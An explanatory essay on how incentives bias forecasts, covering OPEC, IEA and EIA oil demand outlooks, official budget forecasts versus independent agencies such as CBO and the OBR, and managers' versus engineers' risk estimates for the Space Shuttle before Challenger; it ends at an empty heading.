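OPEC's 2026 demand forecast was now 3.3 mb/d above the EIA's and 3.4 mb/d above the IEA's. Different 2025 baselines accounted for about 1.1 mb/d of the gap with the EIA but only 0.5 mb/d of the gap with the IEA. The IEA and EIA forecasts for 2026 were nearly the same because the IEA started from a higher 2025 figure and expected a larger fall.

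Baseline demand estimates change as data arrive, which can make revisions to growth forecasts misleading. In August, the IEF (2026) showed the IEA's growth forecast for 2026 dropping by about 0.5 mb/d in a month. The forecast level of demand had dropped by only 0.2 mb/d, because the IEA had also raised its 2025 estimate by 0.3 mb/d. Between July and November, the IEA raised its 2025 estimate by a total of 0.5 mb/d and the EIA raised its own by 0.4 mb/d, which brought both closer to OPEC's July figure. OPEC raised its estimate as well, so the gap barely narrowed, but the revisions make it harder to dismiss OPEC's high baseline as salesmanship.

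The heads of OPEC and the IEA held a rare meeting on 12 May and promised a stronger dialogue, S&P Global reported. The gap between the two organisations' forecasts of demand growth for 2026 still widened, from 1.8 mb/d in July to 2.9 mb/d in November.

### Harmonising the long-term outlooks

Comparing forecasts for 2050 requires converting more than the baseline. *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (Raimi, Joiner and colleagues, 2026), written for Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, makes 15 scenarios from eight organisations comparable, though the EIA is not among them. For oil, this takes five steps.

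1. **Units.** OPEC reports liquid fuels in barrels a day, Japan's Institute of Energy Economics (IEEJ) in tonnes of oil equivalent, and ExxonMobil in quadrillions of British thermal units (BTU) a year. One mb/d corresponds to about 1.832 quadrillion BTU a year, so ExxonMobil's 209 quadrillion for 2050 becomes about 114 mb/d.
2. **Energy content.** A conversion like that depends on how much energy a barrel contains. OPEC counts 7.33 barrels of oil equivalent to the tonne, while the IEA gives a typical range of 7.15 to 7.40. Across the outlooks and fuels, assumptions of this kind vary by up to 10%. The world used 104.7 mb/d of liquids in 2024, so an uncorrected difference of 10% could amount to about 10 mb/d.
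3. **Biofuels.** Some totals cover only oil and others include ethanol and biodiesel. The IEA's Current Policies scenario has oil demand of 113 mb/d in 2050, according to Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025). The harmonised figure for all liquids is 117.2.
4. **Regions.** Fuel for international ships and aircraft belongs to no single country. Most outlooks assign it to the region it comes from, but the IEA and IEEJ do not. For Asia, Africa and the Middle East together, OPEC's figure is 15.7 mb/d above the IEA's Current Policies figure, nearly twice the gap for the whole world. Regional figures from the two are therefore not comparable without a further correction.
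5. **Scenario type.** Raimi and colleagues sort scenarios into those that assume no new policies ("reference"), those in which policy keeps developing ("evolving policies") and those designed to meet a climate target.

The last step involves the most judgement. Raimi and colleagues group some scenarios because their emissions look similar, so the scenarios in a group agree more than they would if grouped by assumptions alone. OPEC's reference scenario also includes some unspecified future policy changes, so it isn't an exact counterpart of the IEA's Current Policies scenario.

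Harmonised figures are also not directly comparable with published ones. OPEC's 2025 outlook forecast demand of 122.9 mb/d in 2050, which becomes 125.5 after harmonisation. In June 2026 OPEC raised its published forecast by 1.2 mb/d to 124.1, which would look like a cut if compared with the harmonised figure.

### How much depends on the scenario

The table shows harmonised demand for liquid fuels in 2050, with 2024 demand of 104.7 mb/d for comparison. It leaves out scenarios built around climate targets.

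| Publisher | Scenario | Type | 2050 (mb/d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEC | Reference | Reference | 125.5 |
| IEA | Current Policies | Reference | 117.2 |
| ExxonMobil | Reference | Reference | 114.4 |
| IEEJ | Reference | Reference | 107.5 |
| Equinor | Plazas | Reference | 102.7 |
| IEA | Stated Policies | Evolving policies | 100.3 |
| TotalEnergies | Trends | Reference | 96.2 |
| BNEF | Energy Transition | Evolving policies | 89.0 |
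| bp | Current Trajectory | Evolving policies | 85.7 |
| Equinor | Walls | Evolving policies | 84.8 |
| TotalEnergies | Momentum | Evolving policies | 75.1 |

OPEC's figure is 25.2 mb/d above the IEA's Stated Policies scenario. Comparing it with the IEA's Current Policies scenario instead removes 16.9 mb/d, about two-thirds of the gap. The remaining 8.3 mb/d is closer to a real disagreement between the two organisations. Scenario type doesn't explain all the differences between forecasts, since the reference scenarios alone range from 96.2 to 125.5 mb/d.

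Because so much depends on the scenario, the IEA's choice of which scenarios to publish became a political issue. It dropped the Current Policies scenario after 2019, and in its 2024 outlook all three scenarios showed oil demand peaking before 2030. It brought Current Policies back in November 2025, saying there was value in revisiting it now that the world had moved past the pandemic.

The American think tank NCEA welcomed the change. In *Return of Realism* (2026), it complained that every scenario in the 2024 outlook assumed countries would carry out their energy transition plans, and that none followed the path the world was on. American coal power supports part of this criticism. The IEA's Stated Policies scenario in 2024 showed it falling by more than 95% by 2050, but as Raimi and colleagues describe, the Trump administration has since ordered coal plants to stay open and offered money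 to keep them running.

The case against treating Current Policies as the realistic scenario is that it assumes governments will pass no further energy policies for 25 years. It is also cautious about new technology, which adds to the high demand it projects. NCEA's description of the alternative, Stated Policies, is too harsh, because that scenario counts only pledges that firm policy supports, as Carbon Brief explains. Neither scenario is obviously the better guide, so a reader who wants a forecast has to judge how much of their plans governments will carry out.

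Critics of the revival can point to political pressure from some Republicans, who had accused the IEA of discouraging investment in fossil fuels by publishing early peaks in demand. Carbon Brief noted that the 2025 outlook presented Current Policies first. Changing the order of scenarios can change the impression an outlook gives, even if its numbers stay the same. But the IEA does not appear to have given in to the pressure in its next outlook, in November 2026. Its main scenarios changed little, and it added a new case in which governments respond to the war by moving away from oil faster. In that case, demand falls to 97 mb/d in 2035, compared with just over 101 under Stated Policies, and to 85 in 2050, according to Khaleej Times' *Energy-security response to Iran war could cut oil demand by 4%* (2026).

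OPEC concluded from the same events that concern about energy security keeps countries using oil, whereas in the IEA's new case it leads them to electrify. In June OPEC raised its demand forecast for the third year in a row. Its secretary general, Haitham al-Ghais, cited governments' worries about whether net-zero targets are compatible with energy security, and OPEC pointed to delayed or cancelled climate policies in the United States and the European Union.

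Part of this dispute should be settled long before 2050. OPEC expects Chinese demand to rise from 16.9 mb/d in 2025 to nearly 19 mb/d in 2035, whereas in almost every other scenario that Raimi and colleagues examined, China uses less oil by 2050 than it does now. OPEC also expects world demand of 113.3 mb/d in 2030, about 11 mb/d above the plateau in the IEA's 2025 Stated Policies scenario. Demand would have to grow by 1.9 mb/d a year to reach that level from OPEC's November forecast for 2026, compared with an average of 1.2 mb/d a year between 2000 and 2024.

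### Do oil producers forecast high demand?

Selling oil is not enough to make an organisation publish high forecasts. ExxonMobil is near the top of the table with OPEC, but even the highest scenarios from bp, Equinor and TotalEnergies have the world using less oil in 2050 than in 2024. The reference scenario from IEEJ in Japan, which imports nearly all its oil, shows demand rising.

This rules out the simplest version of the incentive explanation, but not a more careful one. A forecast that goes against the forecaster's interest is especially informative, but it is not clear that these forecasts do. European oil companies also sell gas and electricity, and they answer to investors and governments that care about climate policy, so a declining oil scenario may suit them. Most OPEC governments depend on oil revenue and own reserves that will last for decades. They have more to lose than bp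 if the world comes to believe that oil is in decline, and OPEC's 2050 figure is the highest.

The EIA offers another check, since it has no oil to sell. In January 2026 OPEC expected oil demand to grow by 1.4 mb/d that year, the EIA by 1.1 and the IEA by 0.9. The National judged in February that OPEC and the EIA more or less agreed on demand growth, but by November the gap between them had widened from 0.3 to 2.2 mb/d, with OPEC still higher. A constant interest in high forecasts does not explain why the gap grew so much. OPEC may have expected the disruption to pass more quickly than the EIA did. Its interest may also have changed, because a war that makes importers look for alternatives gives exporters more reason to reassure them.

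The IEF's tables also compare forecasts of the number that matters most to OPEC, which is how much crude the world needs from OPEC+ after subtracting everyone else's supply from total demand. In July OPEC put this at 42.3 mb/d for 2026 and the EIA put it at 36.1. But 5.5 of that 6.2 mb/d gap was already present in the figures for 2025, and much of it probably comes from the United Arab Emirates, which left OPEC and OPEC+ in May 2026. OPEC's published figures for OPEC+ crude still include the country, while the IEA and the EIA appear to count its output as non-OPEC+ supply. Unless the figures are harmonised, a reader could mistake this change of membership for a much larger bias, of several million barrels a day.

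### The record so far

These forecasts are hard to score because the three bodies disagree about how much demand grew. In November 2025, according to the IEF (2025), OPEC expected demand to have grown by 1.3 mb/d that year and the EIA expected 1.0. By August 2026, OPEC's estimate of 2025 growth was 1.3, the EIA's was 1.2 and the IEA's was 0.8. Measured against OPEC's estimate, OPEC's forecast was exactly right and the EIA's was 0.3 too low, but against the IEA's estimate they were 0.5 and 0.2 too high. A fair comparison would need a rule specifying which body's data to score against, and forecasts made well before the end of the year.

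Older long-term outlooks contain large errors, but these do not fit the accusation that the IEA favours clean energy. In a 2012 IEA scenario designed to limit warming to 2°C, solar power reached 2,200 terawatt-hours in 2035. Actual generation had almost reached that level by 2024, at 2,100 terawatt-hours. An agency trying to promote clean energy would probably have projected faster solar growth. World coal demand has also grown faster than outlooks expected. Scenarios are not forecasts, so neither difference counts as a failed prediction, but together they look more like ordinary difficulty in foreseeing technology and policy than consistent bias.

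None of the three organisations foresaw the war in their January forecasts for 2026, which is little evidence of their skill, but their later revisions are more informative. By June the IEA and the EIA expected demand to fall by more than 1 mb/d, while OPEC still expected growth of about 1.0 mb/d. OPEC then cut its growth forecast to 0.8, 0.6 and finally 0.2 mb/d. Repeated cuts can mean that a forecaster is slow to take in bad news, but the IEA and the EIA also kept cutting their forecasts as the disruption continued. OPEC's forecast of the level of demand moved less than its growth forecast, from the 106.5 mb/d reported in Qazinform's *OPEC forecasts higher global oil demand in 2027* to 105.7 mb/d in November.

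Changes in stocks provide a rough test of that last figure, 105.7 mb/d, before the final data arrive, because any oil used beyond what is produced has to come from storage. The EIA puts 2026 production at 101.7 mb/d, and the IEA's figures imply 101.5. If demand is 105.7, storage has to supply about 4 mb/d all year, or roughly 1.5 billion barrels. OPEC estimates that stocks fell by 0.54 billion barrels between February and the end of September, and both the IEA and the EIA expect them to rise in the last quarter. OPEC may count about 1.1 mb/d more than the EIA in both supply and demand, as its 2025 baseline suggests, but stocks would still have to fall by about 1.1 billion barrels. Storage data are imperfect, especially outside the OECD, but the unrecorded fall would have to be about as large as the one OPEC estimates.

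OPEC's growth forecast for 2026 therefore looks too high, whatever the reason, but its 2025 baseline may be no worse than the others. A reader can include OPEC's baseline in an average and leave out its growth forecast. The three 2025 estimates average 105.0 mb/d, and the IEA's and EIA's growth forecasts average a fall of about 2.4 mb/d, which gives about 102.6 mb/d for 2026. Averaging all three published forecasts for 2026 would give 103.5 mb/d.

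## Government budgets: official optimism and independent forecasters

A finance ministry predicts how fast the economy will grow, uses that to estimate tax revenue, and then forecasts the budget deficit. Faster growth means more revenue, so an optimistic ministry can show a smaller deficit without cutting programmes or raising taxes. If growth is slower than predicted, the deficit will be larger than promised, but by then a year or more will have passed and another government may be in office.

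In 2001, the White House forecast budget surpluses totalling nearly $5 trillion over ten years. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) calls that forecast a major factor in persuading Congress to approve long-term tax cuts. The ten-year outlook soon became a $5 trillion deficit.

Some ministries gain from pessimism instead. Canada underestimated its deficits in the late 1980s and early 1990s, then overestimated them from 1994 to 2004, perhaps because it had adopted a balanced-budget target and missing the target would have been worse than beating it (asymmetric loss).

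### Official forecasts in 33 countries

Frankel collected official forecasts of growth and the budget balance from 33 countries and compared them with outcomes. Twenty-six are European, because European Union rules lead governments there to report their forecasts. The others are the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Chile, Mexico and South Africa. In the table, a positive number means forecasts were too optimistic on average.

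| Years ahead | Budget balance (% of GDP) | GDP growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Frankel's explanation for the rise is that distant years are more uncertain and so leave more room for wishful thinking.

Much of the error in the budget forecasts came from errors in forecasting growth. When growth fell one point short of forecast, the budget balance typically fell short by about half a point of GDP. At that rate, growth forecasts that were 1.8 points too high would account for about 0.9 points of the 1.5-point overestimate of the budget balance three years ahead. The rest may come from spending above plan, or from ministries publishing targets rather than predictions.

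The size and direction of the bias vary widely between countries. American and British budget forecasts three years ahead were too optimistic by about 3% of GDP. This was roughly the size of their actual deficits, so both governments kept forecasting that their deficits would disappear. Forecasts in Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were too pessimistic on average.

Official forecasts were more optimistic in booms. When GDP was at its long-run trend, growth forecasts three years ahead were 1.6 points too high, and each percentage point of GDP above trend added about 0.7. The forecast for an economy 3% above trend would therefore be about 3.6 points too high. Frankel also found more optimism when GDP was far from trend in either direction, as if officials expected booms to last and slumps to end quickly. The evidence for slumps is weaker, because in the full sample this test explains less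 of the variation than the one that looks only for booms.

Some of this pattern would appear even if every official were honest. Many of the European records used for the three-year comparison run only from 2001 to 2009, so they end in the global financial crisis, which few forecasters of any kind foresaw. Hindsight can also contribute. If the trend line is fitted to the whole period, it includes years that the forecasters had not yet seen, and a year looks like a boom partly because growth slowed afterwards. Anyone who failed to predict the slowdown will then seem to have been made too optimistic by the boom.

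For the United States at least, official forecasts can be compared with those of forecasters who have no budget to defend. The White House also publishes errors since 2002 in forecasts of average growth over six years, though its table mislabels those rows as consumer prices. Its own forecasts were 1.3 points too high, compared with 0.9 for CBO's and 0.8 for the Blue Chip panel's. The White House was 0.6 points more optimistic than CBO over two years, but only 0.4 points more optimistic over six. Its bias grew with the horizon, but CBO's and the Blue Chip panel's grew more. Wishful thinking by officials therefore cannot be the main reason that American growth forecasts get worse at longer horizons.

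### What deficit limits do to forecasts

The EU's Stability and Growth Pact limits the deficits of countries that use the euro to 3% of GDP. A government near the limit can cut spending, or it can forecast enough growth to bring next year's projected deficit under 3%. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, a follow-up to Frankel's study, most euro countries with deficits above the limit predicted every year until the 2010 crisis that their deficits would fall below it.

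In Frankel's full sample, budget forecasts two years ahead were more optimistic in countries subject to the pact than in other countries, by 0.9% of GDP. The differences at one and three years were smaller and could be due to chance. Frankel attributes the extra optimism to booms, since each percentage point of GDP above trend added about 0.5% of GDP to the two-year bias in pact countries. But that regression does not let the bias in other countries vary with the business cycle, so part of the 0.5% is the ordinary effect of a boom, which is nearly 0.3% of GDP across all the countries two years ahead.

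In the five years before countries adopted the euro, their growth forecasts were too optimistic, but Frankel found no such bias in their budget forecasts. Admission depended on the deficits they actually reported, so an optimistic budget forecast would not have helped them. After they joined, such a forecast became useful. The incentive explanation therefore fits the budget forecasts well, but it fits the growth forecasts less well because they were already too optimistic before the rule applied. The pact also cannot explain the large biases in the United States and Britain, which were not bound by its limit.

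### Testing for bias and correcting it

An average error is a poor basis for correcting a forecast if the size of the error depends on how high the forecast is, as the evidence on booms suggests it does. The standard test, which Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed in 1969, allows for this by fitting a straight line through past forecasts and outcomes:

outcome = a + b × forecast + error.

If the forecasts need no correction, the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1. Growth then averages 3% when the forecast is 3%, and 1% when the forecast is 1%. The test checks whether the data are compatible with a = 0 and b = 1 jointly.

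Suppose a ministry has this record over five years, in per cent:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast growth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Actual growth | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The forecasts average 3 and the outcomes 2.2, so the ministry was 0.8 points too optimistic on average. The slope b is calculated from each year's deviations from these averages. The products of the forecast and outcome deviations add up to 6, and the squared forecast deviations add up to 10, so b = 6/10 = 0.6. The line passes through both averages, so a = 2.2 − 0.6 × 3 = 0.4. Even with only five years of data, the test rejects a = 0 and b = 1 at the 5% level (the F statistic is 18, and the critical value is 9.55).

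If the ministry now forecasts 4%, the corrected forecast is 0.4 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8%, while subtracting the average error would give 3.2%. For a forecast of 1%, the regression makes no correction, while subtracting the average error would give 0.2%. This ministry is too optimistic only when its forecasts are high. Over the five years, the root mean squared error is 1.02 points for the raw forecasts, 0.63 after subtracting the average error, and 0.28 with the regression. The last figure overstates the regression's accuracy because the line was fitted to the same five years.

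The intercept and slope have to be interpreted together, so the positive intercept does not mean that the ministry is pessimistic. A slope below 1 means that the forecasts vary too much, as they would if forecasters were competing for attention. If the slope is above 1, the forecasts stay too close to the average, possibly because the forecaster has a reputation to protect.

The correction is less reliable in practice than in the example. Forecasts for several years ahead overlap, so a single recession can cause large errors in three or four of them, and a long record may contain only a few independent errors. A failed test also does not establish a motive. In addition, a ministry that expects the correction can adjust its forecasts to offset it.

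### Independent forecasters

A government can instead have its forecast made by someone who doesn't gain from it. Congress created CBO in 1974 so that it would not have to rely on the President's figures, though the President still publishes his own. Britain went further in 2010 with the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), whose forecast is also the government's official forecast. Since 2013, EU law has required euro-area governments to use economic forecasts that an independent body, often a national fiscal council, produces or endorses. Endorsement is the weaker arrangement because a council that considers anything from 1.0% to 1.8% plausible has no grounds to object if the ministry chooses 1.8% every year.

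Frankel presents Chile as the model to follow. A finance minister can always blame a deficit on temporary bad luck, so in 2000 Chile gave the job of estimating the economy's long-run trends to independent expert panels. Chile's growth forecasts for the year ahead were on average 0.8 percentage points too low, while those for the whole sample were 0.4 points too high, and the country ran budget surpluses in the boom of 2002–07. But Frankel's budget data for Chile begin in 1977, so part of its good record came before the panels existed. Copper prices also rose from 2003 to 2008, and the extra revenue would have made almost any budget forecast look cautious.

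Official forecasts have also been realistic in the Netherlands. An economics agency produces the growth forecasts, but the Finance Ministry makes the revenue forecasts itself, so independence cannot be the whole explanation. Frankel cites research that attributes this realism partly to the Dutch practice of planning budgets around long-run trends.

Governments usually choose whether to adopt these institutions, which weakens all such comparisons. A government that wants honest forecasts is more likely to create an independent forecaster, and might have forecast honestly without one. Comparing a country with its own past helps only a little, because governments often reform after a crisis, when growth is about to recover and forecasts would have looked better anyway. The EU's 2013 requirement left euro members less choice, but it also came just before a recovery. CBO and the White House are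 easier to compare because they forecast the same economy, although the White House's policy assumption may explain part of CBO's advantage.

Independent forecasters make large errors too. CBO (2026) found that its June 2024 projection of revenue for fiscal year 2025 was $334 billion, or 6%, too low, even after it allowed for later legislation. Its projection of the deficit was $214 billion too high. Both errors were pessimistic, whereas official forecasts are usually optimistic, and much of the deficit error came from a rule that forbids CBO to guess at future policy. It had projected $76 billion in customs duties, but the new administration raised tariffs and the Treasury collected $195 billion. Without customs duties, the error in the deficit projection would have been $95 billion, or 0.3% of GDP. CBO thinks rising asset prices probably contributed to the rest of the revenue error by increasing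 receipts from capital gains.

The OBR has mostly erred towards optimism about growth. For years it expected British productivity to recover more than it did, and in November 2025 it cut its assumption for medium-term productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0%. The OBR must also take the government's stated policy as given, so its forecasts included planned increases in fuel duty that ministers cancelled year after year. This means a government can reduce its projected deficit by promising a tax rise that it never carries out, even though it cannot choose its growth forecast.

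CBO's deficit projections for the coming budget year have missed by an average of 1.1% of GDP in either direction, compared with 1.8% for the White House's. The gap overstates CBO's advantage because CBO removes the effect of laws passed after its projection when measuring its errors, while the White House compares its estimate with the actual deficit.

### Forecasts that opponents must agree on

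Many American states use a consensus commission, in which rival parts of the government must agree on one revenue forecast. In Florida, representatives of the governor, the two legislative chambers and the legislature's research office meet in an estimating conference, and a forecast becomes official only if all of them accept it. In Michigan, the executive and the fiscal agencies of both chambers meet in a conference where outside economists also present forecasts.

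Each participant has a veto, so a governor who wants a high forecast must persuade people who may want a low one, and will probably have to show them the data. Once they agree, neither side can balance its spending plans by assuming more growth. The method depends on the participants having different interests, because a governor and legislature that both want to spend can agree on a forecast that is too high.

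A commission's forecasts can also be less accurate than an independent agency's. If the White House and CBO had split the difference on every forecast since 2002, their compromise forecasts would have been about 0.7 points too high over two years and 1.1 over six, compared with 0.4 and 0.9 for CBO alone. Congress would still have avoided debating two incompatible budgets.

Comparisons between states have not settled whether commissions make forecasts more accurate, and they also have the problem that states choose their own procedures. The lessons may not apply to national governments. Nearly every state has to balance its budget, so a forecast that is too high can force spending cuts in the middle of the year. A national government that can borrow does not have this reason for caution, which applies to states with or without a commission.

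### The White House and CBO in 2026

In April, the White House forecast average growth of 3.0% to 2036, while CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) forecasts 1.8% from 2027 onwards. The White House budget office (OMB) updated its spending and revenue estimates in September, but its *Mid-Session Review* (2026) contains no new growth forecast. Econbrowser's *The Blackest Black Box Mid-Session Review Ever* concludes that the April forecast still stands.

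The gap for 2026 depends on the measure. Over the four quarters of the calendar year, the forecasts are 3.5% and 2.2%, a gap of 1.3 points. For the fiscal year that ended in September, they were 2.7% and 2.3%, a gap of 0.4 points, according to CRFB's *Trump CEA Projections Tracker*. The fiscal year includes the weak last quarter of 2025 and leaves out the last quarter of 2026. The tracker also shows that the President's Council of Economic Advisers had projected growth of about 4% a year from 2025 to 2028, well above the budget office's own forecast.

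Small differences in growth add up over a decade. The think tank American Action Forum estimates that revenue under the President's budget would be $7.8 trillion lower on CBO's assumptions than on the White House's, and attributes this to the difference in growth. CRFB calculates that the White House projects deficits $6.7 trillion lower than CBO's baseline through 2036. The budget's policies account for only about $0.4 trillion of that gap, and different baselines and economic assumptions account for the rest.

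Some of the White House's forecasts are less optimistic than CBO's. CBO's *An Analysis of Spending Proposals in the President's 2027 Budget* (2026) projects $3.2 trillion less non-interest spending over ten years than the White House does, and Medicare accounts for $1.5 trillion of the difference. CBO notes that it could not make its usual comparison of deficits because the budget request contained no totals for deficits or debt.

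A reader could correct both growth forecasts using the past errors. The White House expects growth to average 3.3% across 2026 and 2027, and subtracting its past bias of 1.0 percentage points leaves 2.3%. CBO expected about 2.0%, and subtracting its bias of 0.4 points leaves 1.6%. In December 2026 the OECD forecast growth of 2.5% for 2026 and 2.4% for 2027, according to ABC Color's *La ODCE proyecta que la economía de Estados Unidos crecerá por encima* (2026). The OECD's figures are calendar-year averages and draw on an extra year of data, so the comparison is rough, but the correction moves the White House's forecast closer to them and CBO's further away. The 0.4 points of optimism that all the forecasters shared after 2002 may be largely due to two deep recessions, and there is no strong reason to expect it every time. The White House's additional 0.6 points are more likely to persist,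 because its policy assumption and its stake in the forecast have not changed. Subtracting only those 0.6 points gives 2.7%.

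## The Space Shuttle: managers' and engineers' estimates of losing a vehicle

A budget office forecasts the same things every year, so readers can measure its past errors and correct for them, but they can't do this for a disaster that has never happened. On 28 January 1986, on NASA's 25th space shuttle flight, Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch and its seven crew members died. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the report of the presidential commission on the accident (the Rogers Commission), the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000, a rate at which NASA could expect to lose one shuttle in 300 years of daily launches.

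### Where the two figures came from

The higher estimates were based on the failure record of earlier rockets. Louis Ullian, the safety officer who had to decide whether the shuttle should carry explosives to destroy it if it fell towards a city, counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Many of those rockets were new designs with faults that engineers later fixed, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature solid-fuel rockets. He thought special care might bring it below 1 in 100. The shuttle had two such boosters, which doubled the risk.

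Feynman estimated the risk from the three main engines using their running time. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and failed seriously perhaps 16 times, with only three failures in the second half of that time. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so another 250,000 seconds would amount to 500 uses. If at least one new kind of failure appeared in that time, the risk would be at least 1 in 500 per engine per mission. Some failures would affect only one engine, so he took 1 in 500 as a minimum for all three together, excluding the risk from known problems that engineers had yet to solve.

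He also collected other people's estimates of the risk from the engines.

| Source | Chance of failure per flight |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Engineers also disagreed with each other. Rocketdyne's engineers, who were assessing their own company's product, gave a figure about 33 times lower than that of the engineers at Marshall, and the outsider gave the highest figure.

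In a lecture the following year, Feynman (1987) described asking three engineers and a manager at Marshall to write down their estimates. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it, then said he was 100% confident, and finally gave 1 in 100,000. Writing the answers down first kept the manager from influencing the engineers, but the engineers knew the same test results, so their agreement was weaker evidence than three independent estimates would have been. Unlike some nuclear-safety studies, Feynman's exercise did not test anyone's skill with probabilities on questions with known answers.

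The managers' figure was a "design objective" of one booster failure in 100,000 uses. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told Congress in March 1986 that the agency had reached it by engineering judgement rather than calculation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) report in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* that NASA's experts gave risk analysts this figure without any formal analysis behind it.

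A design objective specifies how safe the boosters should be. It is not an estimate, because it would be the same even if every booster in a test had exploded. It could become an estimate if tests showed that the boosters met it, but ruling out a risk above 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 launches without a failure. Before Challenger's last flight, NASA had flown the shuttle safely 24 times, which at the same confidence level rules out only risks above about 12%.

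NASA also gave a single estimate, 1 in 100,000, for the boosters, the engines and the whole vehicle. These could not all be right, since a failure in either the boosters or the engines could destroy the vehicle. The agency had a higher estimate too. Bryan O'Connor, a later director of shuttle operations, said the estimate before Challenger was 1 in 10,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*.

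### Estimates that NASA set aside

NASA's distrust of numerical risk estimates went back to the Apollo moon programme, when one analysis put the chance of a successful mission below 5%. Jones writes in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that NASA's administrator feared such numbers could do "irreparable harm" and ended the risk analysis.

NASA had some reason to distrust the results. Paté-Cornell and Dillon explain that the Apollo analysts had used deliberately cautious failure rates for each subsystem, and the effect of this caution compounds when the rates are combined. For example, a mission that depends on 100 parts, each with a 0.1% chance of failing, succeeds about 90% of the time. If analysts raise each chance to 3% to be safe, the calculated chance of success drops to 5%. More accurate failure rates would have fixed this, but NASA largely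 gave up the method.

The question came up again because the shuttle was due to launch plutonium-powered spacecraft, and the White House wanted risk estimates before approving such flights. According to Jones, the first study found that boosters of this kind had failed in about 1 launch in 40, but NASA decided to assume 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. A 1983 report for the Air Force used the historical record to estimate that a booster would fail on 1 shuttle launch in 35. The Harvard Crimson's *Mass. Rep. Demands Explanation on Booster* reported its conclusion that more optimistic figures had "no quantitative justification at all". A federal panel on nuclear safety used 1,903 earlier launches to reach a lower estimate of 1 in 1,000, and was still arguing with NASA about it when Challenger was lost.

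Silveira objected that the old launches did not reflect advances in design or the extra safety margins of rockets that carry people. This is a reasonable objection to using 1 in 25 unchanged. But for 1 in 100,000 to be right, NASA's boosters had to be about 4,000 times safer than their predecessors, and the agency had no data to support an improvement of that size.

### What each group stood to gain

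NASA depended on Congress for money, and the shuttle had weaker support there than Apollo had had. According to Jones, the agency won approval by exaggerating how often the shuttle would fly and how much it would save. A high estimate of the risk of losing a shuttle would have undermined those promises and could have stopped launches carrying plutonium. NASA both operated the shuttle and assessed its safety, as AI developers now do with their own systems.

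Engineers, like managers, were under pressure mostly to understate risks. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F because cold stiffens the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints. The forecast was far colder. Officials at Marshall called the advice appalling and asked them to reconsider. During Thiokol's internal discussion that followed, a senior executive told the head of engineering to put on his "management hat", and the company approved the launch. Engineers might also have had a reason to overstate risks, since they could be blamed if a part they had called safe failed. Feynman's engineers at Marshall wrote down their estimates after the accident, when a very low number would have looked foolish. The Air Force report is better evidence that people had recognised the danger in advance.

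### How probabilistic risk assessment works

GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1996) defines probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) as a systematic way to measure how likely an accident is in a complex system and how much damage it would do. PRA is most useful when the whole system has seldom failed but data exist on its parts.

An analyst begins with an event that could start an accident, such as hot gas getting past the first seal in a booster joint. The analyst then draws an event tree, which branches wherever more than one outcome is possible. For example, the second seal may hold or fail, and escaping gas may miss the fuel tank or burn through it. The probability of each path is the product of the probabilities along it, each conditional on what has already happened. For a branch such as a pump failure, the analyst may draw a fault tree, which traces the failure back to the combinations of component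 failures that could cause it. The probabilities are based on component failure rates from tests and past use. The total risk is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that end in the loss of the vehicle.

Finding failures with a common cause is the difficult part. Suppose each of the two rubber rings sealing a joint fails on 1 flight in 100. If the failures are independent, both rings fail on 1 flight in 10,000. But cold weather stiffens both rings at once. If the second ring fails half the time when the first one does, both fail on 1 flight in 200, 50 times as often. Before the Challenger accident, NASA had reclassified the joint from a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle to one with a backup, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003).

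### What one loss does to the odds

A simple calculation shows how strongly Challenger should have changed people's minds. Suppose that one of the two figures must be right. If the risk on each flight is p, and flights are independent, the probability of exactly one loss in 25 flights is

25 × p × (1 − p)²⁴.

The probability of exactly one loss in 25 flights is about 0.196 if the chance of loss per flight is 1 in 100, the engineers' figure, and about 0.00025 if it is 1 in 100,000, the managers' figure. This record is therefore about 790 times more likely under the engineers' figure. Suppose someone was 99% sure of the managers' figure and gives the engineers' figure the other 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Under Bayes' rule, multiplying those odds by 790 gives about 8 to 1, so this person should now be about 89% sure of the engineers' figure.

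Nearly all of the change comes from the one loss. If the risk were 1 in 100 per flight, there would still be a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row, so they would have raised the same person's confidence in the managers' estimate only from 99% to 99.2%. Officials who cited past successes as proof of safety were relying on evidence that barely distinguished the two estimates. Near misses were more informative. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite work by Kaplan showing that a Bayesian analysis of the shuttle's near misses before Challenger could have indicated a much higher risk.

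The 89% also assumes that no other figure is possible. If the risk were 1 in 10 per flight, the probability of one loss in 25 flights would be 0.199, almost the same as at 1 in 100. The accident therefore made the managers' figure very hard to defend, but it did not establish that the engineers' figure was right.

### The final record

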